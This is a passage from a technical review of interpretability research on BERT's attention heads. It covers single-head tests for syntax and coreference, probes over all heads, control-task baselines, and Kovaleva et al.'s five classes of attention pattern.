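Here *x* runs over the sentences, and dep is 1 if the two tokens have a dependency relation and 0 otherwise. The researchers left out attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention on average and seemed to be a default target.

Alignment was highest in the middle layers. The head with the highest alignment, 0.42, attends to the previous token. Its attention hardly changes between sentences, and it scores well because 42% of neighbouring tokens in the text have a dependency relation. That share falls to 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart.

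The fixed-offset baseline guards against this mistake. It shows that the BERT heads for noun modifiers and prepositions do little more than a positional rule could. Head 4-10 is harder to judge, because it is the best head for four relations and the best fixed guess for each of them is the next word. But it must do more than attend to the next word, since it scores 82.5% on passive auxiliaries, where always guessing the next word scores 40.5%.

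A fixed offset is still a weak baseline. In English, a rule such as "attend to the nearest verb on the left" would find the right verb for many direct objects at any distance. Applying it requires identifying verbs, but not objects. Clark and colleagues did not test rules of this kind, so we can't tell from their results whether a head follows the object relation or combines position with parts of speech.

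Some heads cover long distances. In an example from *LLMs as a synthesis*, a head for possessives attends sharply from "its" to "plant" across five other tokens. But *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) reports that one head in layer 7 captures the shorter links between verbs and objects, while another in layer 3 captures the longer ones. The best head for a relation may therefore capture only some of its instances.

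Languages with other word orders offer a stronger test, and Clark and colleagues had suggested trying one. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, tested multilingual BERT on the same 1,000 sentences in 18 languages. In English the subject often stands right before its verb, while in Hindi the object usually comes between them. The best fixed offset found 39% of subject links in English but only 10% in Hindi. A single head in layer 3 found 60% in English and 52% in Hindi. A fixed offset can't easily explain that result, although the rule "attend to the next verb" would work in both languages.

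Distance still affects how well models represent a relation. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal vectors of five models, including BERT-base, ModernBERT and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In all five, the probes recovered fewer grammatical links as the distance between words grew, with a steep drop over the first few words. Relations whose governing words vary more in meaning were also harder to recover. Since dependents in Clark et al.'s heads mostly attend to their governing words, Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that varied governing words make an attention head's task harder. They measured vectors, not attention, so this remains to be tested.

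### No single head for the whole sentence

Clark and colleagues also scored each head on all relations together. The best head, 7-6, found the governing word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. They noted that BERT's heads barely improve on the baseline for many relations, and wrote, "we would not say individual attention heads capture dependency structure as a whole".

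This agrees with earlier work on translation. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained models to translate from English into seven languages, using between 200,000 and 51 million sentence pairs. Each model's encoder had six layers of eight heads. For each head, they computed a maximum spanning tree, which joins all the words in a sentence through the set of links with the greatest total attention. They gave the algorithm the true root of each sentence.

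On 1,000 English sentences, the best of the 336 heads recovered 38.87% of the links between words. A simple chain linking each word to the next recovered 35.08%, random weights 10.1% and a parser trained on annotated sentences 88.22%. In two of the seven models, no head scored higher than the chain. The trees that scored well were mostly chains too.

Htut and colleagues built trees from BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in the same way, and these were also only slightly better than a chain of neighbouring words. In multilingual BERT, Ravishankar and colleagues found a head that beat the chain in each of the 18 languages, by margins ranging from 1 point in French, Italian and Chinese to 13 in Czech and German. When they fine-tuned the model to parse sentences, the best head's score for German rose from 49% to 76%. A single head can therefore hold most of a sentence's structure after fine-tuning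 for parsing, but ordinary pre-training doesn't produce such a head. Probes that combine many heads recover more of the tree.

### A head for coreference

Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same thing, as "the board" and "it" do in "the board met, and it vetoed the budget". The earlier expression is the antecedent of the later one. Clark and colleagues tested the heads on CoNLL-2012, a collection of documents with annotated coreference, after cutting each document to 128 tokens. They counted a head as correct if the main word of an expression attended most to the main word of one of its antecedents.

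Clark et al. compared the heads with three simple methods. The first picks the nearest other expression, and the second picks the nearest one with the same main word. The third is a rule-based system that looks for an identical expression, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any other. It stops at the first rule that yields a match and picks the nearest match.

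| Method | All (%) | Pronouns (%) | Proper names (%) | Other noun phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest expression | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

Head 5-4 beats the same-word method by 13 points overall and by 18 on ordinary noun phrases, so it must do more than match identical words. Clark and colleagues suggested that it can match synonyms. A neural network built for coreference scored 83%, though on full documents and with a different way of finding the expressions.

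The test is easier than full coreference resolution. It includes only expressions that have an antecedent, so it doesn't measure whether the head can detect that an expression is new. Cutting the documents also removes the most distant antecedents. Clark and colleagues again chose the best head after seeing the scores, although a 13-point lead is too large to be luck alone in a sizeable collection.

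*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes two similar heads in layer 23 of a newer large language model. When the model is about to produce a singular pronoun, these "Pronoun Selection" heads attend to its antecedent. The researchers found them by altering the model's internal activity, whereas Clark and colleagues only compared attention with annotations.

### Grammar heads in newer models

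*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) calls the tendency to form such heads "syntactic attention structure" and measures it with a version of Clark et al.'s method. The score is the average accuracy of the best head for each relation, with more weight given to common relations. Aoyama and Wilcox adapted this score to decoder models by using the strongest attention to or from each word.

They then followed the score through training. In small two-layer GPT-2-style models, it rose abruptly between 16 million and 64 million tokens of training text. In the larger Pythia models, it rose at around 512 million tokens, and performance on a grammar test improved right after. Choosing the best head can't produce such a jump, because the number of heads stays the same throughout training.

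The amount of training text also matters. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences, each for 15,000 steps. The abrupt rise appeared with the larger datasets. The most common relations all emerged at about the same dataset size, which suggests that the model learns them together.

Grammar is more concentrated in single heads in some models than in others. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) studied translation in three multilingual decoders by copying one head's activity from one run of the model into another. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single head strongly influenced which sentence structure the model used, with up to three to five times the effect of an average head in its layer. In mGPT, the strongest head had less than twice the average effect.

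A model may not need the heads whose attention matches the grammatical relations in a treebank. In four of GPT-2 small's heads, verbs attend to their subjects clearly more often than they would by always attending to the word at a fixed distance. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four heads to attend to a different noun, and the model still usually continued the sentence in a way that fitted the true subject.

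## Coenen et al.: grammar read from all heads at once

The best single head in BERT-base finds only about a third of the governing words in ordinary text. Different heads do well on different relations, so the 144 heads together may contain much more grammatical information than any one head. Coenen and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training simple classifiers on the attention weights of all the heads at once. Clark and colleagues did the same that year with a different kind of classifier and more baselines.

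### The model-wide attention vector

For an ordered pair of tokens, Coenen and colleagues took the weight that the first token gives the second in every head of every layer. In BERT-base this makes a list of 144 numbers, which they called the model-wide attention vector:

$$a(i,j) = \left(\alpha^{1}_{ij}, \alpha^{2}_{ij}, \dots, \alpha^{144}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $\alpha^{k}_{ij}$ is the weight from token *i* to token *j* in head *k*. The vector from "budget" to "vetoed" differs from the vector in the other direction, because attention isn't symmetric. The entries don't sum to 1, since each comes from a different head's matrix.

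A linear classifier multiplies each entry by a learned coefficient $c_k$ and adds up the products and a constant *b*. If the total is positive, the answer is yes.

$$s(i,j) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{144} c_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ij}$$

The example below shortens the vector to four heads and uses invented numbers. The question is whether two words in "the board vetoed the new budget" have a dependency relation. The constant is −2, and the column headings give the coefficients.

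| Pair | Previous-word head (×1) | Next-word head (×3) | Object head (×6) | Determiner head (×5) | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| budget → vetoed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 1.50 | yes |
| budget → board | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −1.65 | no |
| new → budget | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.38 | yes |
| vetoed → the | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.65 | yes |

The last answer is wrong, because this "the" depends on "budget". The next-word head has a positive coefficient because neighbouring words are often related, and here that causes the error. With 144 heads, the other heads' weights might correct it. But a linear classifier can only add up the evidence, so it can't, for example, ignore the next-word head whenever the object head is active. Coenen and colleagues chose such a simple classifier because, if it is accurate, the attention vector itself probably encodes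 the relation.

### How well the classifiers did

The researchers took 3.1 million examples from the Penn Treebank, converted to dependency relations. They kept the 30 relations with more than 5,000 examples each, ran the sentences through BERT-base and left out [CLS] and [SEP].

The first classifier predicted whether two tokens have a dependency relation. The data contained equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, with 30% held back for testing, and the classifier was 85.8% accurate. The second classified only related pairs, by type of relation. It was trained on 300,000 pairs and was 71.9% accurate on 150,000 others.

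Coenen and colleagues report no baseline for either figure. Guessing would score 50% on the first task, because the classes are balanced. On the second, always choosing the most common relation, between a preposition and the word it modifies, would score 12%. The paper also lacks more demanding comparisons: the same classifiers on an untrained BERT, a classifier given only the distance between the words, and one given only the words themselves.

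A classifier could score well above 50% accuracy using only the distance between words. A 25-word sentence has 300 pairs of words, of which 24 are linked. It also has 24 pairs of neighbours. If 42% of these are linked, the share that Vig and Belinkov found for neighbouring tokens, then about 10 neighbouring pairs are linked and 14 are not. A rule that labels only neighbours as linked would therefore find 10 of the 24 linked pairs and mislabel 14 of the 276 others. On a balanced test with randomly chosen unrelated pairs, it would be right about 68% of the time. Coenen and colleagues don't describe how they chose their unrelated pairs, so the size of this effect in their data is unknown.

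An accuracy of 85.8% is also far too low for parsing a sentence. If the classifier is equally accurate on linked and unlinked pairs, it would find about 21 of the 24 links in the 25-word sentence but also mistake about 39 unlinked pairs for links.

The second classifier's results vary widely by relation. In this selection, precision is the share of the classifier's answers for a relation that are correct, and recall is the share of the relation's cases that it labels correctly.

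| Relation | Test cases | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of preposition | 17,146 | 78 | 97 |
| Determiner | 15,322 | 81 | 95 |
| Preposition | 17,797 | 79 | 92 |
| Subject | 14,084 | 72 | 83 |
| Direct object | 7,957 | 74 | 66 |
| Adjective modifier | 10,830 | 68 | 48 |
| Subject of passive verb | 1,255 | 30 | 14 |
| Auxiliary | 6,914 | 64 | 8 |

The classifier does worst on auxiliaries, such as "has" in "has vetoed", although one head, 4-10, links them to their verbs 81% of the time. The same head is also the best one for three other relations, so a large weight in it is good evidence that two words are related but poor evidence of how. The classifier's input doesn't include the words themselves, which would often be enough to identify the relation.

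The rest of the paper concerns BERT's word vectors. Coenen and colleagues explain mathematically why squared distances between vectors can match distances in a parse tree, and they show that the vectors separate different senses of a word, such as those of "die". They don't sort heads into types or report which heads their classifiers relied on.

### Clark et al.'s two probes

Clark and colleagues gave their classifiers the harder task of picking each word's governing word from all the other words in the sentence. The usual measure for this is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which a parser picks the correct governing word, without having to name the relation. In "the board vetoed the new budget", five words depend on another word, so a parser that gets four of them right scores 80.

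The first probe uses only attention. The probability that word *i* governs word *j* is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ji}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of heads. The formula includes attention in both directions, as the tests of single heads did. Training sets the 288 coefficients $w_k$ and $u_k$ and leaves BERT unchanged.

These coefficients are the same for every pair of words, which is a handicap. A head for determiners is useful when the dependent is "the" and useless when it is a verb. The second probe therefore adjusts the coefficients to the words, using GloVe vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence:

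$$w_k(i,j) = W_k \cdot [v_i; v_j], \qquad u_k(i,j) = U_k \cdot [v_i; v_j]$$

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k} \big[w_k(i,j)\, \alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k(i,j)\, \alpha^{k}_{ji}\big]\Big)$$

Here $[v_i; v_j]$ is the GloVe vectors of the two words joined end to end, and $W_k$ and $U_k$ are the rows for head *k* in two learned matrices. Each dot product gives a coefficient for head *k* that depends on the word pair. For "the" and "cat", the probe should learn to rely mostly on the determiner head.

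Clark and colleagues tested both probes on the Penn Treebank against three baselines.

| Method | UAS |
|---|---|
| Always pick the next word | 26 |
| Untrained network's attention with GloVe | 30 |
| GloVe with distances between words | 58 |
| BERT's attention only | 61 |
| BERT's attention with GloVe | 77 |

The untrained network kept BERT's learned word and position vectors but had random weights everywhere else. Its score of 30 shows that the probe can't learn to parse from word vectors and arbitrary attention. However, this baseline understates how much grammar can be predicted from the words alone, because every term in the formula contains an attention weight. If the untrained heads spread their attention almost evenly, the dependent's vector $v_j$ adds the same amount to every candidate's score and doesn't affect the choice. The probe can then favour words that often govern others,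 such as verbs, but can't match a governing word to a particular dependent.

The more informative baseline, at 58, is a small neural network that receives the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words but no attention. BERT's attention alone scores only 3 points higher, but attention combined with GloVe scores 19 points higher, so attention carries a good deal of grammatical information beyond word identity and distance.

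For comparison, Clark and colleagues cite a score of 80 for Hewitt and Manning's (2019) structural probe, which recovers trees from the vectors of a single BERT layer. They took the similar scores as a sign that the vectors hold little syntactic information that attention lacks. This is weak evidence, because the structural probe has a different training goal and its score (undirected UAS, or UUAS) ignores the direction of links.

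### What a successful probe shows

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as the model. With enough training data, a flexible classifier can learn a task from any input that identifies the words, even if the model has learned no grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, which replaces the correct answers with random ones that stay fixed for each word.

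For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "new" gets the last-word rule, it attaches to "budget" in "the board vetoed the new budget" and to whatever word comes last in any other sentence. The rules have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

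Hewitt and Liang tested this on the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has no attention heads.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Network with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

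The two part-of-speech probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer learns random labels almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Neither 2019 study of BERT's attention included a control task. The attention-only classifiers probably can't memorise much, since they have few coefficients and don't receive the words. The probe with GloVe can memorise more, because with word vectors of 300 numbers, a common size, it would have 172,800 coefficients instead of 288.

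*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the model's representations might help too. It reports a probe that reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels, although another experiment in the paper had suggested that this probe learned little by itself.

Researchers still use the method and adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching an internal state into a model will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the text, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. A similar control for Coenen and colleagues' first classifier would shuffle the labels among word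 pairs that are equally far apart.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information can be read out of the model, not that the model uses it. Clark and colleagues accepted this limit because they wanted to know what BERT had learned, whether or not it used that knowledge for a given prediction.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models whose syntax is easier for probes to read also handle grammar better. They trained three kinds of probe on the internal vectors of 32 models, then gave the models pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A model passes if it assigns that sentence the higher probability. Across all the pairs, no probe's accuracy significantly predicted how well a model did. On three of four difficult sets of sentences, most models' success on a pair matched the probe's success at finding the crucial link only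 40% to 60% of the time. The result may not hold for attention, because these probes read vectors. Agarwal and colleagues also did not alter the models to test what information the models use.

Timkey and Linzen did alter a model when they redirected GPT-2's four subject heads to the wrong noun. They scored the model's interpretation from 0, matching a sentence with only the wrong noun, to 1, matching a sentence with only the true subject. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 must get most of its information about the subject in other ways.

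### Later uses of attention from every head

*Undivided Attention* (2020) reused the probe with GloVe to compare versions of BERT that lack some of the intermediate blocks between attention layers. Removing these blocks had little effect on the probe's scores. Ravishankar and colleagues, in their study of 18 languages, read each tree from a single head. When they fine-tuned only the model's value matrices on parsing, the best head's UUAS for English rose from 47 to 64, compared with 71 when they fine-tuned the whole model. A layer's values don't affect its own attention weights, but they change the vectors from which later layers compute theirs.

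Biologists use a method similar to the attention-only probe on protein language models, which learn from chains of amino acids much as BERT learns from text. These models' attention indicates which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) describes an earlier method that fitted coefficients to all 660 heads of one such model. Only about 102 heads received a non-zero coefficient, and a plain average of the ten best heads gave better contact predictions than the fitted combination. In Thorstenson's own tests, a plain average tied with fitted coefficients when both methods had 50 labelled proteins, and 10 proteins were enough to choose the heads. For this task, finding the right heads matters more than weighting them precisely. The contact signal largely disappeared in the two decoder models tested.

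Other researchers use attention from all heads to detect hallucinations, which are statements by a language model that its source text or the facts don't support. *Lookback Lens* (2024) measures how much each head attends to the supplied text rather than to the model's own recent output. A classifier using these 1,024 numbers outperformed one using 16,384 numbers from the model's internal vectors. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) combines the average attention each token receives in every head with measures of entropy. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) found that a small subset of heads in Llama-3.1-70B carries most of the useful signal.

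A classifier of this kind works only for the model it was trained on, because the same position in the vector corresponds to an unrelated head in another model. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For an example token, the two models' lookback measures at the same head positions had a correlation of only 0.04. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their parts of the output projection leaves the layer's output unchanged.

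Their detector therefore treats the heads within a layer as interchangeable. It builds on *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), which represents a text as a network with tokens as nodes. Bar-Shalom and colleagues label each link between two tokens with the attention weights between them from every layer and head, the same information as the model-wide attention vector. On models absent from its training data, the detector beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 points on a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100.

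## Kovaleva et al.: five classes of attention pattern

In August 2019, Kovaleva et al. started from what the attention matrices look like, whereas Clark et al. and Coenen et al. compared attention weights with linguists' annotations of grammar. Kovaleva et al. inspected matrices from BERT-base before and after fine-tuning and saw the same few shapes in many heads. They then trained an image classifier to count the shapes and looked for signs that any of them carry grammar or meaning.

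### From six patterns to five classes

Their classes build on six patterns that Vig described in *Deconstructing BERT* (February 2019), where he drew each head's attention as lines between words. His example input was "I went to the store. At the store, I bought fresh strawberries." BERT splits "strawberries" into "straw" and "##berries". The right-hand column gives the closest of the five later classes for each pattern.

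| Vig's pattern | Example | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | "i" → "went" | Diagonal |
| Previous word | "went" → "i" | Diagonal |
| Same or related words | "store" → both occurrences of "store" | Heterogeneous |
| Same or related words in the other sentence | second "store" → first "store" | Heterogeneous |
| Other words that help predict the word | "straw" → "##berries" | Heterogeneous |
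| Special tokens | "store" → both [SEP] tokens | Vertical |

Vig compared pictures of attention to Rorschach tests, because people may see in them what they expect, and called his interpretations preliminary. Three of his patterns depend on what the words mean, whereas Kovaleva et al.'s five classes depend only on the shape of the pattern, so a program can assign them without using the text.

The drawings below show one matrix of each class for an input with two segments, "dogs bark" and "cats purr". The rows are the attending tokens, and the columns are the same seven tokens in the same order. A # marks a large weight.

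```
        Vertical   Diagonal   Vertical +   Block     Hetero-
                              diagonal               geneous
[CLS]   ...#..#    #......    #.....#      ####...   ..#..#.
dogs    ...#..#    #......    #.....#      ####...   ....#..
bark    ...#..#    .#.....    .#....#      ####...   .#...#.
[SEP]   ...#..#    ..#....    ..#...#      ####...   .#.....
cats    ...#..#    ...#...    ...#..#      ....###   .#.....
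purr    ...#..#    ....#..    ....#.#      ....###   ..#.#..
[SEP]   ...#..#    .....#.    .....##      ....###   ....#..
```

In a vertical matrix, all tokens attend to the same few tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP]. In a diagonal matrix, each token attends to the previous or the next token. The third class combines the vertical and diagonal patterns. A block matrix has dark squares because tokens attend within their own sentence. This pattern requires a task with two sentences, such as MRPC or RTE. A heterogeneous matrix has no fixed shape and varies with the input, and this class includes every matrix that doesn't fit the other four. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reports the same five patterns.

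Kovaleva and colleagues thought the first three classes most likely come from pre-training, while block and heterogeneous matrices might reflect grammar or meaning. They considered the heterogeneous class the more likely of the two to do so.

### Counting the patterns

To estimate how common each class is, the researchers fed random examples from several GLUE tasks into BERT models fine-tuned on those tasks. They labelled about 400 of the resulting attention matrices by hand, 30% of them as vertical, and then trained a convolutional neural network with eight convolutional layers to classify them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 out of 1 on the labelled matrices. The researchers don't mention a separate test set, so the network may do less well on new matrices.

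The researchers applied the network to up to 1,000 validation examples for each of seven GLUE tasks. All the patterns recurred across heads and tasks. The share of patterns classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% for MRPC to 61% for QQP, although both are paraphrase tasks.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the count on five tasks with the original classifier but with BERT models that they had fine-tuned themselves. Three of the tasks show how much the mix varies:

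| Task | Vertical (%) | Diagonal (%) | Vertical + diagonal (%) | Block (%) | Heterogeneous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 31.8 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 3.4 | 39.8 |
| STS-B | 35.5 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 50.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 37.8 |

The heterogeneous share for MRPC is 8 points higher than in the original count, so these percentages are only rough. They also change considerably when Sun and Marasović remove the part of the attention weights that can't affect a head's output. Oddly, the classifier found far more blocks in SST-2 than in the two-sentence tasks, even though each SST-2 input has only one sentence and so has no sentence pair for the blocks to separate. Perhaps a head that attends broadly over a single sentence produces one large, even square, which the classifier labels as a block.

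### An upper bound on informative heads

Kovaleva and colleagues described the share of heterogeneous heads as an upper bound on the share that could capture structure beyond neighbouring words and separator tokens. A head with a purely diagonal matrix attends by position, whatever the words are. A heterogeneous matrix shows that the head responds to something else in the input, but not necessarily to grammar or meaning. For MRPC, at most 32% of heads could therefore capture such structure.

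A later study suggests that heads with heterogeneous matrices aren't especially important either. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) trained a smaller classifier on the same 400 matrices, with an F1 of 0.81. For each of five fine-tuning runs per task, they removed as many heads as they could while keeping 90% of the model's performance. Heads that survived in every run were no more likely than others to have heterogeneous matrices (the correlation was 0.015).

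However, the share isn't a strict upper bound, because the classifier makes mistakes in both directions and sorts individual matrices rather than heads. A share of 50% could mean that half the heads are always heterogeneous or that every head is heterogeneous on half of its inputs.

A more serious problem is that a head can track a grammatical relation and still produce a regular attention matrix. In head 8-10, which Clark and colleagues identified as a direct-object head, most words that aren't nouns attend to [SEP]. In a sentence with one direct object, the matrix could show a strong [SEP] stripe and one dark cell where the object attends to its verb. A classifier that judges the overall picture might well label this matrix vertical, and it would most easily miss the heads most specialised for a rare relation.

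### Looking for meaning in the matrices

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested directly whether heads link words that are related in meaning. They used FrameNet, a database of sentences annotated with frames. A frame describes a typical situation and the roles in it. For example, words such as "sell" and "spend" evoke a commercial transaction, whose roles include a buyer, a seller and goods.

The researchers kept only sentences of at most 12 tokens, because longer ones are more likely to evoke several frames while FrameNet annotates only one. They also required role phrases of at most three tokens and excluded linked words less than two tokens apart, so that a head couldn't score well by attending to neighbours. This left 473 sentences, which they ran through BERT without fine-tuning. For each head *h*, they took the largest weight among the token pairs $L_s$ that make up the annotated link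 in sentence *s*, and averaged over the sentences:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{473} \sum_{s=1}^{473} \max_{(i,j) \in L_s} \alpha^{h}_{ij}(s)$$

Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave "he" a high weight in the row for "agitated". The researchers described this as limited evidence that some heads specialise in such relations.

Kovaleva et al. noted that both scores lie above the 99th percentile of the values for all heads. But if those values are the 144 averages, about two heads must lie above that percentile, because 1% of 144 is 1.44. The scores themselves are more informative. Attention spread evenly over 12 tokens would give each token 0.08, so the two heads gave linked words about two and a half times as much. Part of that excess comes from taking the largest weight whenever a link includes several token pairs. The paper doesn't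 compare linked words with unlinked words at the same distance, which would show how much of the rest is due to meaning. The two heads also seem unnecessary for GLUE, since disabling either one didn't lower accuracy on any task.

The next test concerned vertical stripes. A stripe on a noun or a negation word might show that fine-tuning had taught the model to emphasise words that matter for the task. To measure the strength of a stripe on token *t*, the researchers added up the attention it receives from all *L* tokens and divided by *L*:

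$$A_h(t) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha^{h}_{it}$$

In the vertical "dogs bark" matrix from the first section, this gives 3.40/4, or 0.85, for [SEP] and 0.05 for "dogs". The researchers computed this measure for nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, 17 negation words and the special tokens. If an input had several tokens of one kind, they used the highest value.

The stripes were almost entirely attention to [CLS] in earlier layers and to [SEP] in later ones. After fine-tuning, some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects (in MRPC, RTE and QQP) or to negation words (in QNLI), but these weights were negligible compared with those of the special tokens. The researchers concluded that the stripes generally come from pre-training and not from reasoning about the task. Similarly, in the final layer's [CLS] row, which feeds the output layer, the most attention went to [SEP] in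 four tasks and to punctuation in the other three.

Finally, Kovaleva et al. searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects or nouns to pronouns. All the candidates they found had diagonal matrices. These words are often adjacent in English, and without a fixed-offset baseline like that of Clark and colleagues, the test couldn't be used to distinguish a grammatical head from a positional one.

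Kovaleva and colleagues suggested that English might therefore show less variety of patterns than other languages, and proposed studying languages that put the verb last or have free word order. The 18-language study by Ravishankar and colleagues doesn't answer this, because they scored heads against treebanks and didn't count patterns. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* found that attention to program code resembles attention to English in most surface respects, and attributed this to BERT's architecture. This is weak evidence about human languages, because code has its own rigid order.

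### How fine-tuning changes the matrices

The same researchers measured how much fine-tuning changes each head. They wrote out all the weights in a head's matrix as one long list, before (*a*) and after (*b*) fine-tuning, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the matrix hasn't changed. Kovaleva et al. averaged it over up to 1,000 examples per task. The last two layers changed most in every task except QQP. Sun and Marasović confirmed the finding about the last two layers in their own models.

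Large weights dominate this measure. Suppose a row changes from (0.85, 0.15, 0) to (0.85, 0, 0.15), where the first number is the weight on [SEP]. All the attention to ordinary words has moved to a different word, but the similarity is still 0.97. Changes in the middle layers, where [SEP] gets most of the attention, could therefore be larger than they appear.

To find out how much pre-training and fine-tuning each contribute to performance, Kovaleva and colleagues compared BERT without fine-tuning, BERT fine-tuned from random weights, and ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The table gives their accuracies for six tasks, and the score for always choosing the most common answer, as reported by Prasanna and colleagues.

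| Task | Most common answer (%) | Pre-trained only (%) | Random weights, fine-tuned (%) | Pre-trained and fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 68 | 31.6 | 68.3 | 82.3 |
| SST-2 | 51 | 49.1 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| QQP | 63 | 60.9 | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 53 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 64.6 |
| QNLI | 51 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| MNLI | 35 | 31.7 | 61.0 | 78.6 |

Fine-tuning raised pre-trained BERT's scores by an average of 35.9 points across seven tasks. Kovaleva et al. inferred that the last two layers encode task-specific features that account for the gain, while earlier layers hold more basic information that the fine-tuned model still uses. On four of six tasks, the random-weights model did no better than always choosing the most common answer, which supports their view that pre-training supplies useful knowledge.

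The inference about the last two layers is weaker. On MRPC, the model without fine-tuning had an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 31.6%, the scores of a model that never predicts "paraphrase". Its output layer had evidently not learned the task, so part of the 35.9 points may come from training that layer. Changes also accumulate from layer to layer. If fine-tuning altered every layer slightly, the top layers would receive the most altered vectors, and their attention could change most even if their own parameters had changed no more than those of lower layers.

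An experiment by Hao and colleagues (2019), cited in the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), provides better support. When Hao and colleagues reset the lower layers of a fine-tuned BERT to their original weights, performance did not fall dramatically, so those layers hold little that is specific to the task.

Fine-tuning changed the upper layers' weights, but Prasanna and colleagues found similar proportions of the five classes before and after it. According to Rogers and colleagues, the changes made heads focus on [SEP] rather than on linguistically interpretable patterns. They wrote that if attention to [SEP] is a no-op, fine-tuning "basically tells BERT what to ignore".

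### What each shape does to a head's output

*The geometry of BERT* (Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione, 2025) describes the five classes as the first attempt at such a classification and derives what a head with each pattern would output. It replaces each pattern with an idealised matrix. Cells in the pattern get the largest possible weight, other cells in the same row get zero, and rows with no cells in the pattern get equal weights throughout. Multiplying this matrix by the value vectors gives the head's output.

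The table shows the method applied to the value vectors from the first section, which were (1, 0) for [CLS], (3, 1) for "dogs", (0, 2) for "bark" and (0, 0) for [SEP].

| Pattern | Name in the paper | Output for [CLS] | Output for "dogs" | Output for "bark" | Output for [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, on "dogs" | Directional gate | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Vertical, on [SEP] | Directional gate | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
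| Main diagonal | Open gate | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Previous token | Backward contextual gate | (1, 0.75) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Block, "dogs bark" | Cluster | (1, 0.75) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.75) |
| No pattern | Closed gate | (1, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) |

A vertical head sends the same vector to every token, a head that attends along the main diagonal passes on each token's own value, and a block head averages the values within the block. The 2019 scheme puts the main diagonal and the previous-token line in a single diagonal class, though they do quite different things.

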